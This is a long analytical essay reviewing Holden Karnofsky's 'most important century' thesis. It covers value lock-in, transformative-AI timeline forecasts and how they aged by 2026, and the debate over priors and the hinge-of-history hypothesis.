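Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Firms and nations outlive their members and change a great deal. Software can also last forever, but it rots. In *Will World Government Rot?* he explains that each change to a large program tends to make its parts depend more on one another, until further changes become so difficult that someone starts again from scratch. Legal codes and empires seem to age similarly, and he suspects a world government would too.

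Engineers can already copy software perfectly, but it still decays because the machines and customers around it change. An AI that enforces a constitution might have the same problem on a larger scale. Unlike an empire, the AI might be able to redesign itself completely while keeping its goals, but this again raises the problem of checking that the new version has kept them.

Hanson also thinks MacAskill's story requires one AI project to race past everyone else very suddenly, which he doubts would happen. MacAskill's later paper relies on this less, since treaties and well-defended territories could last without a single winner. Hanson has since written in *Beware Competent World Govt* that he had missed the most worrying scenario, a world government that works well and has bad values.

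A coalition could also fail to fix its values permanently. Its founders have to agree on what the AI will enforce before the AI has the power to hold them to the agreement, and each has reason to fear that a partner will tamper with the AI. Even a government made up of copies of one person might split once the copies had led different lives.

Distance would further weaken central control. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so no capital could govern the galaxy in the usual sense. If settlers sent the same AI to 100 billion star systems, and each copy had a one-in-a-billion chance of abandoning its original goals, about 100 copies would do so. If defence is easy, the other copies couldn't defeat those 100, but the 100 couldn't spread either, and almost all of the galaxy would stay as its founders left it. But if attack is easy, even one of them could spread and overturn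 the founders' goals across the galaxy.

New weapons have upset military balances before. Castles, for example, favoured defenders until attackers found ways round them. MacAskill replies that such inventions must eventually run out. A reader of his EA Forum summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, argued more generally that technological and economic change drive social change, so society should settle as they slow down. This seems right as a tendency, but even slow change adds up over a billion years. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a critique of MacAskill's 2022 book, lists "early plasticity, later rigidity" among the book's contentious claims about history.

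People have often predicted that their regimes or institutions would last. The Nazis said their Reich would last a thousand years, and it lasted twelve. John Adams, whom Assadi quotes, predicted in 1787 that American institutions "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years", and it is too early to tell whether he was right. Failed predictions are good evidence against claims that a particular regime will last, but weaker evidence about rulers with AI, because earlier rulers all had to rely on people, who changed their minds and died.

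### How much lock-in the thesis needs

Karnofsky's claim about humans could be true even if no values or institutions become permanently fixed. For his claim about the galaxy, he outlines three possible long-run futures: governments fix whatever they like, competition produces a predictable result, or the world stays open and unpredictable. If all three are possible and what happens this century determines which one we get, he thinks this century could be the most important ever, even if the world stays open.

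MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by only about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Suppose the future will be either excellent or worthless, with even odds. A one-third fall could mean that the odds shift to about 79 to 21, in either direction, or that there is a one-in-three chance that everything is settled by 2100 and a two-in-three chance that nothing is.

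Partial lock-in of this kind would make this century very important, but not necessarily the most important in history, because two thirds of the variance would remain and a later century might settle more of it than ours.

One of Karnofsky's own arguments makes it harder for him to show that this century is the decisive one. He reasons that societies without lock-in keep getting new chances to choose it, while a few years under a government that wants it could make it permanent. If so, a world that had avoided lock-in by 2100 would probably lock in later. At a 1% chance per century, lock-in would be almost certain within 1,000 centuries and would take 100 centuries on average, so the decisive century would probably not be ours.

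An open society could protect itself with rules that nobody can repeal, which would itself be a limited form of lock-in. Karnofsky notes that digital minds running much faster than ours could live through a lot of history before 2100. That supports his case for this century's importance only if AI that can produce such minds arrives early enough in the century.

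## The 2021 forecasts of transformative AI and how they have aged

Four of the eleven posts in Karnofsky's series are mainly about when transformative AI will arrive. In *AI Timelines*, he put the chance of its arrival at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The table compares his figures with three of the sources he drew on.

| | By 2036 | By about 2060 | By 2100 |
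|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | more than 10% | 50% | 67% |
| Survey of AI researchers | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Biological anchors | more than 10% | 50% (by 2055) | 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |

The sources define advanced AI in different ways, but Karnofsky thought all of them meant something at least as capable as PASTA. If so, their figures are slightly too low for PASTA.

### Biological anchors

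Karnofsky relied most on Cotra's biological anchors method, which assumes that transformative AI will arrive once somebody can afford to train it. He summarises the method in five steps.

1. Size: take Carlsmith's estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, and assume that the AI model needs ten times as much, in case artificial networks are less efficient. By this measure GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, was a little smaller than a mouse brain.
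2. Length of a try: AI models learn by trial and error. One try might take a second (is this a cat or a dog?) or months (write a scientific paper), and longer tries cost more.
3. Cost of training: use the pattern of past training runs to estimate what enough tries would cost for a model of that size. If each try took days to months, the cost in 2021 was about a million trillion dollars.
4. Falling costs: project how fast chips will get cheaper and how fast better algorithms will reduce the computation needed.
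5. Growing budgets: project how much AI companies will be able to spend on one model, eventually $1 trillion or more. Transformative AI becomes likely when the budget reaches the cost.

With a budget of $1 trillion, the cost in step 3 would have to fall a millionfold.

Technical reviewers argued most about the second step, because many long tasks break down into short ones. An AI that has practised writing a good next sentence can write a whole essay without practising essays. Cotra therefore combined several versions of the calculation. In one of them, developers have to repeat all the computation that animal brains performed during evolution, an assumption Karnofsky considered very conservative.

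The method also assumes that computing power is the main thing holding AI back. Its date is too early if nobody can find a way for an AI to practise scientific research millions of times, and too late if somebody finds a much more efficient way to train AI. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still valued the method for putting limits on the date.

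### Forecasting from the length of the search

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what someone should expect if they knew only how long people had been trying to build artificial general intelligence, how much effort had gone into it, and that nobody had succeeded yet.

His model treats the search as a series of trials with the same unknown chance of success. Suppose that each year since 1956, when the field began, is one trial, and that the first had a chance of 1/N. Every failure is a reason to lower the estimate a little. In the simplest version, after n failures the chance of success within the next m trials is

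m / (N − 1 + n + m)

If N is 300, the 65 failures up to 2020 imply a chance of 16/380, or about 4%, for the sixteen years to 2036. The chance is 9% if N is 100 and 1.5% if N is 1,000. Counting research effort instead of years also makes a large difference. If those sixteen years contained as much research as the previous 65, m would be 65 rather than 16, and the chance with N at 300 would rise to 15%. Davidson's central estimate was 8%, and other plausible choices gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

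A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the method useless because nobody can say what the "first trial" was or how likely it was to succeed. That is a fair complaint about the 8%, but Karnofsky used the report more modestly. He took it to mean that the search has been short and the effort is growing fast, so success soon shouldn't be very surprising. By design, the method leaves out how good AI already is, and by 2026 that is most of the evidence.

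### Surveys and the lack of a field

Karnofsky's survey figures come from 2016, when the researcher Katja Grace emailed leading AI scientists and 352 replied, according to Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*. In Cold Takes' *Are we trending toward transformative AI?*, Karnofsky acknowledged signs that the respondents hadn't thought very hard. Respondents given slightly different wording gave much later dates.

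Later surveys are also weak evidence for any particular decade, because their answers depend so much on wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 in the previous year's survey. The 2023 survey also asked a similar-sounding question, when every occupation would be fully automatable, and the date was 2116.

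Karnofsky admitted that no field of experts studied these topics, and agreed with critics that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular. He also didn't want to leave forecasting to AI researchers, which he compared to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. Still, he thought it would be a mistake to wait for expert consensus, because it might come too late if transformative AI came soon, and because more attention was the best way to find any fatal flaw in his argument. These are good reasons to investigate the hypothesis, but they don't make the forecast dates more reliable.

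### How biological anchors aged

Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He thinks she got most of the hard parts right but made a large mistake about algorithms. AI did improve mainly because companies used more computing power, and she came close on both how much they would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper.

The comparison uses effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. Alexander takes his figures from a 2025 report card by John Crox, who used data from Epoch AI. The other two expected figures imply the table's figure for expected growth in computing power.

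| Yearly growth | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

A simple illustration shows how much this matters. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations. Suppose transformative AI needs a trillion times as much effective compute, a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows g-fold each year, the gap closes in 12 / log₁₀(g) years. That is about 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at the rate Crox found, so the date moves from 2042 to 2032. Correcting only the figure for algorithms gives 13 years, nearly the whole difference. (Real budgets can't grow at a constant rate for decades, which is one reason Cotra's own median fell in the 2050s.)

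Cotra had based her figure for algorithms mainly on one study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match a well-known early system halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 1.7 times a year. She adjusted this down to 1.3, partly because researchers can't work directly on the efficiency of a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and image recognition had become easy. She had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any of the model's other three main components.

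Crox also put the new numbers into Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allows for AI speeding up its own development, and the median moved from 2043 to 2030. The result is useful, but it doesn't independently confirm that transformative AI will arrive then, because the new data only show how fast effective compute has been growing. The amount of effective compute that transformative AI needs is still a guess from biology, and nobody can check it until such AI exists.

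The original model was also too confident. It gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had complained that Cotra entered single values rather than ranges for some of the most important quantities, including progress in algorithms.

Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of two other early critics who come out of the review quite well. He argued that the whole approach was flawed, since brains and evolution were poor guides to what AI would need and a new paradigm would probably make the calculation irrelevant. He also pointed out that if existing methods wouldn't work until the 2050s, people would look hard for better ones, so the true date should be earlier than Cotra's. Alexander thinks that Yudkowsky was right about the date but that the new paradigm hasn't appeared. The nearest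 candidate is letting models compute for longer before they answer, a practice that spread around 2024. Alexander considers this too small a change to count, though that depends a good deal on how one defines a paradigm.

The blogger Nostalgebraist thought the model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law, the exponential improvement of computer chips, would continue. That criticism now looks misplaced, because chips have kept improving about as fast as Cotra expected. But he also warned that a complicated model can depend on one or two weak guesses, and gave her figure for algorithms as an example.

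### Forecasts in late 2026

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made in April and May 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts. The panel gave an 80% chance that AGI, defined as affordable AI that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all desk work, will arrive before 2100. If it does arrive, their median date is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 75% chance that it comes before 2065. Multiplying these probabilities by 80% gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which is close to Karnofsky's 2021 forecast.

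The same experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did, a threshold close to Karnofsky's original definition of transformative AI. That forecast is hard to reconcile with only a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, although one figure is an average and the other comes from medians.

The panel's short-term forecasts have already proved too cautious. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would manage tasks of 3.4 hours at 80% reliability, on METR's measure of task length. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a model at 3.1 hours. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with results over eighteen months and found that superforecasters, researchers, the public and Todd himself had also underestimated progress. Only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only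 slightly.

Open surveys attract people who expect advanced AI sooner. In one run by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the median forecast for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task was 2030, according to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Anyone could take part, so the result probably reflects who was interested as much as what the evidence supports.

AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a great deal. Its scenario *AI 2027* described AI taking over AI research during 2027. In February 2026, the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, then had a median forecast of 2029 for AI that could fully automate coding. By November, he and his colleagues all thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies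 deliberately slowed down. Their test for its arrival is whether a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they changed their timelines mainly because of a new METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Even the most aggressive version of their model, published less than three months before, had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. They were right to change their minds after a surprise that large, but they published quickly, warned of possible errors, and relied heavily on a rough estimate for a single company.

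Kokotajlo discussed his view with Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, on a podcast published on 27 November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026). Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gave about 20%. Erdil doubts that AI researchers could keep improving software very far without more chips and data. Even so, his median for full automation is 2040, twenty years before Karnofsky's median for transformative AI.

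Paul Christiano went further still in *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), an interview from 16 November. He gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. Christiano has recently joined OpenAI's board, though he was speaking for himself. He is also one of the people Karnofsky credited with shaping his thinking in 2021, so although he is very well informed, his forecast is hardly an independent check on the series.

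### How close AI is to PASTA

The most dramatic evidence comes from mathematics. In September 2026 AI apparently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. He says that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Todd reports that in December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem of this kind.

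AI has now clearly done more than recombine what people already know. But mathematics is an unusually favourable field, because a computer can check a proof and a mathematician doesn't have to wait for cells to grow or a factory to be built. PASTA would have to do almost everything that scientists and engineers do, including work where nobody can quickly tell a good result from a bad one.

Task lengths are a broader measure, at least for software. Todd thought AI was on track to handle 6-hour tasks at 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Alexander cites a guess that AI would need to handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously improve itself. Going from 6 hours to a working month of about 170 hours takes just under five doublings. If each doubling takes four to seven months, as METR found for its 50% reliability measure, AI would reach month-long tasks between the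 middle of 2028 and late 2029. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows what task length, if any, amounts to fully automated coding.

Research in the AI companies provides more direct evidence. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They do well at monitoring training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run trained models, and OpenAI says people are still central to the work. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Lifland and his colleagues infer from this that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, so a year's worth takes about seven months. METR would not be surprised if the total speed-up were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

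This is the strongest evidence so far for Karnofsky's mechanism, because AI is already helping to build better AI, though it still falls well short of PASTA. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the regular work of Epoch AI's staff, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and the best model scored 65% on average. A research plan that meets two thirds of the requirements is of little use to an employer unless somebody fixes the rest.

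People also do much of the work in the other sciences. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzes more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. The scientists often asked for ideas about what to investigate, but they usually supplied the specific research question themselves. After about a third of requests, they went back to ChatGPT for clarification, checks or revisions. The study comes from OpenAI and covers people who chose to use its product, so scientists in general probably rely on AI less than these scientists do.

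### A forecast that looks cautious and remains open

Karnofsky's dates now look late, certainly for AI that automates most AI research. But PASTA doesn't exist yet, and 2036 is ten years away. If PASTA arrives in 2029, people who gave it a 50% chance by 2036 will deserve up to five times as much credit as he does for his "more than 10%". If the last parts of research prove hard to automate and PASTA arrives in 2055, his forecast will look excellent and most forecasts from November 2026 will look much too early.

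Karnofsky's larger argument only needs AI to arrive by 2100, so an earlier date helps it only modestly. Replacing his two-in-three chance of PASTA this century with the expert panel's 80% raises his odds from one third to 40% for the claim about humans, and from one sixth to 20% for the claim about the galaxy. Even certainty about PASTA would raise them only to 50% and 25%, because the remaining doubt is about what happens after it arrives.

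## Whether the claim is too improbable to believe

Some critics think the claim that we live in the most important century starts out so improbable that no forecast about AI could make Karnofsky's thesis believable. Civilization might last for millions of centuries, and only one of them can matter most. Karnofsky admits that his own biggest doubt in the past was similar. The objection's strength depends on what "important" means and on the probability one starts from.

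### What "important" means

Parfit first made his claim about the next few centuries while explaining why moral philosophers should care about future generations. His only argument for it, given in a 2015 talk, was that a disaster such as an asteroid could end humanity while everyone lives on one planet, so the danger should fall once people spread to others. The EA Forum's *Hinge of history* entry lists Parfit, Toby Ord and Karnofsky among those who have explicitly endorsed the hinge of history hypothesis.

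Parfit never defined importance, so MacAskill had to. He measures how influential a time is by how much expected good someone can do then by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. (Expected good is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up.) An earlier version of his argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), proposes one megajoule of stored energy as the unit, such as grain in the past or oil today.

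He chose this definition because he wanted to know whether altruists should give now or later. Money that earns 5% a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Anyone who cares mainly about the very long run therefore has a reason to wait, unless today's opportunities are far better than later ones.

On this definition, a time's influence depends on what people know as well as on what happens. If a hunter-gatherer could have changed the whole human future but had no way of knowing it, MacAskill would call their time pivotal but not especially influential.

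Karnofsky's two claims are mostly about whether this century is pivotal. If AI systems replaced humans as the main force in the world, but nobody could have predicted which actions would improve the outcome, the century would be pivotal but not influential in MacAskill's sense. A quiet century could still be influential if people began to settle other stars and most buyers cared little about returns thousands of years away, because a patient altruist could then buy enormous influence for little money.

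Some readers complain that Karnofsky gives no criterion for comparing centuries. They also think his meaning shifts between humans losing their central role, a civilization filling the galaxy, and a general sense that something enormous is coming, so that the claim always seems to fit the argument at hand. These complaints are partly fair, but Karnofsky does name two events and give odds for each, and he needs no scale of importance if the second event makes values permanent. Otherwise he needs a way to compare upheavals, because AI might cause only one of five on the way to a galaxy-wide civilization, and he doesn't explain how to decide which mattered most.

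### The odds against being influential

MacAskill's main argument starts from the self-sampling assumption, also used in the doomsday argument, that you should reason as if you were a person picked at random from a group. For example, the United Kingdom has about 66.4 million people, so if you are one of them and don't yet know how strong you are, your chance of being among the thousand strongest is about 1 in 66,400.

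He then applies this to everyone who will ever live. If people settled 0.1% of the galaxy's stars, and each star supported as many people as the Earth could while it remains habitable, about a trillion trillion people would be yet to come. Your chance of being among the million most influential people would be one in a million trillion. Even if only a hundred trillion people were yet to come, it would be one in 100 million.

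In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, deBoer gives a popular version of this argument, objecting to the historian Yuval Noah Harari's belief that he lives in the most important period of human history. DeBoer calculates that a 100-year life covers about 0.33% of the 300,000 years that humans have existed. The correct figure is 0.033%, which strengthens his argument. His odds are much less extreme than MacAskill's because he counts only the past.

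Improbable things happen all the time. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet whoever deals the cards should believe the order they see. But if the cards came out in perfect order, you would suspect that nobody had shuffled them. MacAskill thinks that finding yourself at the hinge of history should make you suspicious in the same way, because people would get that impression from faulty reasoning much more often than from its being true. People notice the events around them more than distant ones, and those who want more work on extinction risk have a motive to overstate the risk. He quotes Li Si, a statesman of ancient China, who urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was the one moment in 10,000 ages.

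Bayes' rule shows how much evidence it would take to overcome the odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A probability of 20%, which is within Karnofsky's 15–30%, is odds of 1 to 4. Raising the probability from 1 in 10 million to 20% requires a Bayes factor of about 2.5 million. The table repeats the calculation for other starting probabilities.

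| Starting point | Prior probability | Bayes factor needed to reach 20% | Result with a Bayes factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One century in a billion years | 1 in 10 million | 2.5 million | 0.001% |
| A figure from MacAskill's 2019 post | 1 in 100,000 | 25,000 | 0.1% |
| Karnofsky's figure for a shorter era | 1 in 1,000 | 250 | 9% |
| One of the centuries that could grow this fast | 1 in 82 | 20 | 55% |
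| Ord's count by lifetimes | 1 in 20 | 5 | 84% |

For comparison, MacAskill notes that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and that statisticians call a factor of 100 "decisive". In the 2019 post he also estimated the factor for the hinge claim. If people at the real hinge would certainly see signs of it, and people in one of the past hundred centuries would have mistakenly seen equally convincing signs, the factor is 100. He thought that figure was generous, since the rise of Christianity, the Reformation and the world wars might all have seemed pivotal at the time. If people in ten of those centuries would have made the same mistake, the factor falls to 10.

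If the evidence multiplies the odds by 100, the final probability ranges from negligible to 84% depending on the prior, so much of the dispute is about which prior to use.

### Choosing a prior

Karnofsky accepts that 1 in 10 million looks like the natural prior for a civilization that lasts billions of years. But he thinks a few basic facts raise it before anyone considers AI in detail. People have gone from the first farms to computers and spacecraft in about 10,000 years. He therefore finds it reasonable to expect a galaxy-wide civilization to begin within 100,000 years, or to give it a 10% chance of beginning within 10,000 years. On either estimate, the average century in the period it covers has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one when that civilization begins.

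MacAskill's concessions lead to nearly the same number. He considers fast growth the best argument that our time is unusually influential, because it brings people to dangerous or decisive inventions sooner. He says that someone who sees just a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth should see at least a 10% chance that it falls within our 10,000 years. Dividing 10% among a hundred centuries gives 1 in 1,000 for each. The table's prior of 1 in 82 is harder to defend, because it assumes that the most important century must be one of the 82 that the limit on growth allows. If the chance of that is only 10%, the prior falls to 1 in 820, and the evidence needed rises from a factor of 20 to about 200.

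In 2019 MacAskill put his final probability at 0.1% to 1%, so he and Karnofsky disagreed less about this starting point than about how much the specific case for AI adds to it. Karnofsky needs that case to supply a factor of roughly 180 to 430. In 2026 AI proves famous theorems and helps to build its successors, and no earlier century had anything comparable. This is strong evidence that something unusual is happening, but much weaker evidence that the result will be permanent or that no later century will matter more.

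In the comments on the 2019 post, Ord objected to giving every century the same chance. He argued that extinction or permanent lock-in can happen only once, so early centuries are more likely than later ones to contain the decisive event. He illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession, the simplest case of the method Davidson later applied to AI. Under this rule, if an event could have happened in each of n past centuries and never did, its chance in the next one is 1/(n + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives 1 in 2,002.

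Ord then counted lives instead of centuries. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive today, so the next hundred years account for far more than a two-thousandth of human history. This puts the chance that they are the most important century at about 5%, or 2.5% in the variant he prefers.

MacAskill replied that Laplace's rule fails for other superlatives. Under the rule, the first person ever born would have to be 50% confident of being the strongest person of all time, even knowing that billions would follow. If only three people would ever live, their chances of being the most influential would add up to three quarters, even though one of them has to be the most influential. Ord answered that he would apply the rule only to events that prevent later ones, and being strong doesn't stop anyone else from being stronger.

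He conceded that if his prior were right, there was only a 1 in 2,001 chance that 2,000 centuries would pass without the decisive event. Since they apparently did, we should suspect that the chance per century is far lower than his rule implies. This is strong evidence against the 5% figure, but not against his broader claim that the prior should decline over time. He also reasonably objected that the flat prior would make us nearly certain that neither extinction nor lock-in will happen next century, before we had looked at any evidence about weapons or AI.

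Another commenter noted that many remarkable things have happened early. For example, a flat prior over a long future would have made it very unlikely that life would first reach the Moon within humanity's first million years. A reader answered that the first of something should come early, like the first year in which somebody is called Steve, but the most of something could come at any time, like the year with the most Steves. Lock-in would count as both a first and a most, because the first complete lock-in would also be the last. This is why Karnofsky's case is so much stronger if permanence is possible.

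### Early people and short futures

MacAskill's most extreme figure supports Christiano's point that most of the improbability comes from how early we are. If a trillion trillion people are yet to come, a random person has a one in ten trillion chance of being among the first 100 billion. If the million most influential people all belong to that early group, a random member of the group has a one in 100,000 chance of being one of them. Multiplying the two chances gives MacAskill's one in a million trillion, and being early accounts for 13 of the 18 zeros.

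MacAskill gives some reasons why early people might be the influential ones, though being early doesn't guarantee it. While everyone lives on one planet, a sum of money is a larger share of total wealth than it would be if people lived on many, and people can contact almost anyone else immediately. He thinks this should greatly raise our estimate of the chance that we are the influential ones. But people may stay on Earth for tens of thousands of years, so this supports singling out our era much more than our century.

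Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's hypothesis differs from Parfit's. MacAskill's version includes the assumption that a vast number of people will live after us, so anyone who knew it was true would have no reason to worry about extinction. Parfit meant almost the opposite, that our survival is especially uncertain now.

Mogensen suggests replacing the vast population with a vast *expected* population. The prior is then much higher, because it should be the average of 1/N, not 1 divided by the average of N, where N is the number of candidates for most influential. Suppose civilization is equally likely to last ten centuries or ten million. The average is about five million centuries, and dividing 1 by that average gives a prior of 1 in 5 million. But there is a one-half chance that civilization lasts only ten centuries, in which case each century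 has a 1 in 10 chance of being the most influential, so the correct prior is about 1 in 20. Mogensen calculates that even a 10% chance that the present generation is the last would raise MacAskill's figure by at least thirteen orders of magnitude.

The mathematics is right, but nearly all the added probability comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out. The chance of both being at the hinge and having ten million centuries ahead is still only 1 in 20 million in this example. Karnofsky's claim about the galaxy requires that long future, so Mogensen's correction hardly raises its probability. The correction does more for the claim about humans, which could be true because humans have few centuries left.

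### Whether people can trust such evidence

Karnofsky distrusts any rule that would lead people in the most important century to conclude that they weren't in it. But assuming that your lottery ticket will probably lose also misleads every winner until the draw. The assumption is still reasonable because winners can check the result. A newspaper's report of the numbers is enough to overcome odds of millions to one, since a misprint would almost never happen to match your ticket.

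Ordinary evidence can produce a huge Bayes factor. But nobody can check whether a century was the most important until long afterwards, and people often seem to believe wrongly that theirs is. Karnofsky replies that AI has produced fewer false alarms than its reputation suggests. An Open Philanthropy review of past forecasts found that excitement peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, and the enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. This makes AI forecasts somewhat more credible, but religion, war and politics have also led people to believe wrongly that they lived at the most important time in history.

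Philip Trammell has described another way for believers to become too confident. If an argument has ten steps and a tenth of the remaining readers reject it at each one, only about 35% accept the conclusion. Yet nine out of ten people who reach any given step find the sceptics' objection to it unconvincing. The believers can therefore answer each sceptic and feel that informed opinion is on their side, even though most readers have rejected the argument at some step.

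Karnofsky's argument has several steps, from automated research to explosive growth to a stable civilization. Widespread doubt is some evidence against the whole argument, even when each doubter's reason looks weak. That evidence is stronger when people doubt the argument because they found a gap in the economics than when they simply found the subject silly.

### Influence that grows with knowledge

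MacAskill's other argument doesn't depend on a prior. He thinks that influence has risen through history, mainly because people have learned more, and that it should keep rising.

An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that mice grew out of straw. He probably accepted slavery and torture too. We would rather he had left his money to us than spent it trying to improve the far future. MacAskill thinks the same is true, though less clearly, of someone in 1970, when scientists had not yet developed the idea of nuclear winter and philosophers had hardly begun to study the ethics of population size. Our descendants will probably feel the same way about us. If we have a 60% chance of making the right decision and they have an 80% chance, we should be willing to give up as much as a fifth of the value of a right decision to let them make it.

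He points out that Parfit's views conflict. Parfit thought non-religious ethics was at a very early stage, in which case later people should understand much better what is worth doing.

Mogensen points out that this argument implies we are the most influential people so far, which would also be improbable under the self-sampling assumption. He also doubts that MacAskill can separate spending from investing. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investment but seems to count shaping a religion's values as spending, although both work by changing what later people want. If investment meant any use of resources for the sake of a distant benefit, everything longtermists do would count as investment.

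Even with a clear line between the two, a rising trend in influence might not favour waiting. Suppose that spending a unit of money did 1 unit of good in 1600, 10 in 1900 and 100 today, and that investing it instead would have done exactly as much good each time. In this example influence has grown a hundredfold, but spending is still as good as investing.

A commenter on the 2019 post added that early efforts often achieve the most because nobody else is making them, so starting a field such as AI safety does more good per person than making an established one 1% larger. The commenter also disputed MacAskill's claim that nobody knew about AI risk in 1990, since Alan Turing and other pioneers of computing had discussed it decades earlier.

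The most serious problem for the inductive argument is that wiser people in 2200 can make better decisions only about matters that are still open then. If AI fixes the world's values in 2060, their extra knowledge will come too late, and the argument can't show that this won't happen. It is a better argument for saving money over the next ten or twenty years than over two hundred.

### How brief the danger has to be

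Parfit's version of the hypothesis also requires the danger to pass. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that this "time of perils" will be brief, and a simple calculation shows why its length matters.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, forever. Humanity would then survive four more centuries on average. Halving the risk for this century would raise the average to four and a half. If the risk were 2% a century, halving it for this century would also add half a century. So if the danger never ends, a higher risk doesn't make this century's efforts to reduce it more valuable.

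The result is very different if the risk falls to 1 in 100,000 per century after this one. Halving this century's 20% risk then adds about 10,000 centuries to the average. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the same reduction adds about 1,300, and if it lasts fifty, less than one. The value of acting now therefore depends on the risk falling sharply and fairly soon, and that prediction needs its own evidence.

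Moving to other planets might not produce that fall in risk. As MacAskill notes, Ord attributes almost two thirds of this century's existential risk to misaligned superintelligence, and a hostile superintelligence could probably follow people to a second planet. On Karnofsky's thesis, risk could fall for a different reason, because a civilization that locked in its values might also remove most threats to itself. Thorstad's doubt therefore damages the case for preventing extinction more than it damages the claim that this century could settle the galaxy's future. But that claim still depends on lock-in, which nobody has shown to be likely.

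### MacAskill's change of view

MacAskill is now much more sympathetic to the idea that this is a decisive time. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he contrasted his old "outside view", which expects broad trends to continue, with an "inside view" that works from the mechanisms behind them. He had informally compared their predictions since developing his sceptical argument, and he thought the inside view had done better on the spread of COVID-19, the arrival of vaccines, the growth of solar power and progress in AI.

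He also said that the evidence about AI had improved enormously. AI systems were doing well on tests of machine-learning research, and companies were increasing their investment so fast that AI was going from a tiny share of the economy to a large one. Because that shift can happen only once, he saw it as a concrete reason to think the next five or ten years were special. He took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, but acknowledged that superforecasters did not share many of his views.

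This change of mind is more about the evidence than the prior. If people who reason from mechanisms have a good record, their belief in a coming hinge is less likely to be just a mistake, and the Bayes factor rises. But he kept no formal score, and the successes he lists are forecasts over a few years or decades. They support his view of how soon AI will arrive much more than any view of what will last for a billion years.

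He has also moved away from leaving decisions to wiser successors. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, his paper with Moorhouse, argues that people can't always leave the challenges of advanced AI to later AI systems. It recommends setting up institutions now to stop a few people from gaining extreme power.

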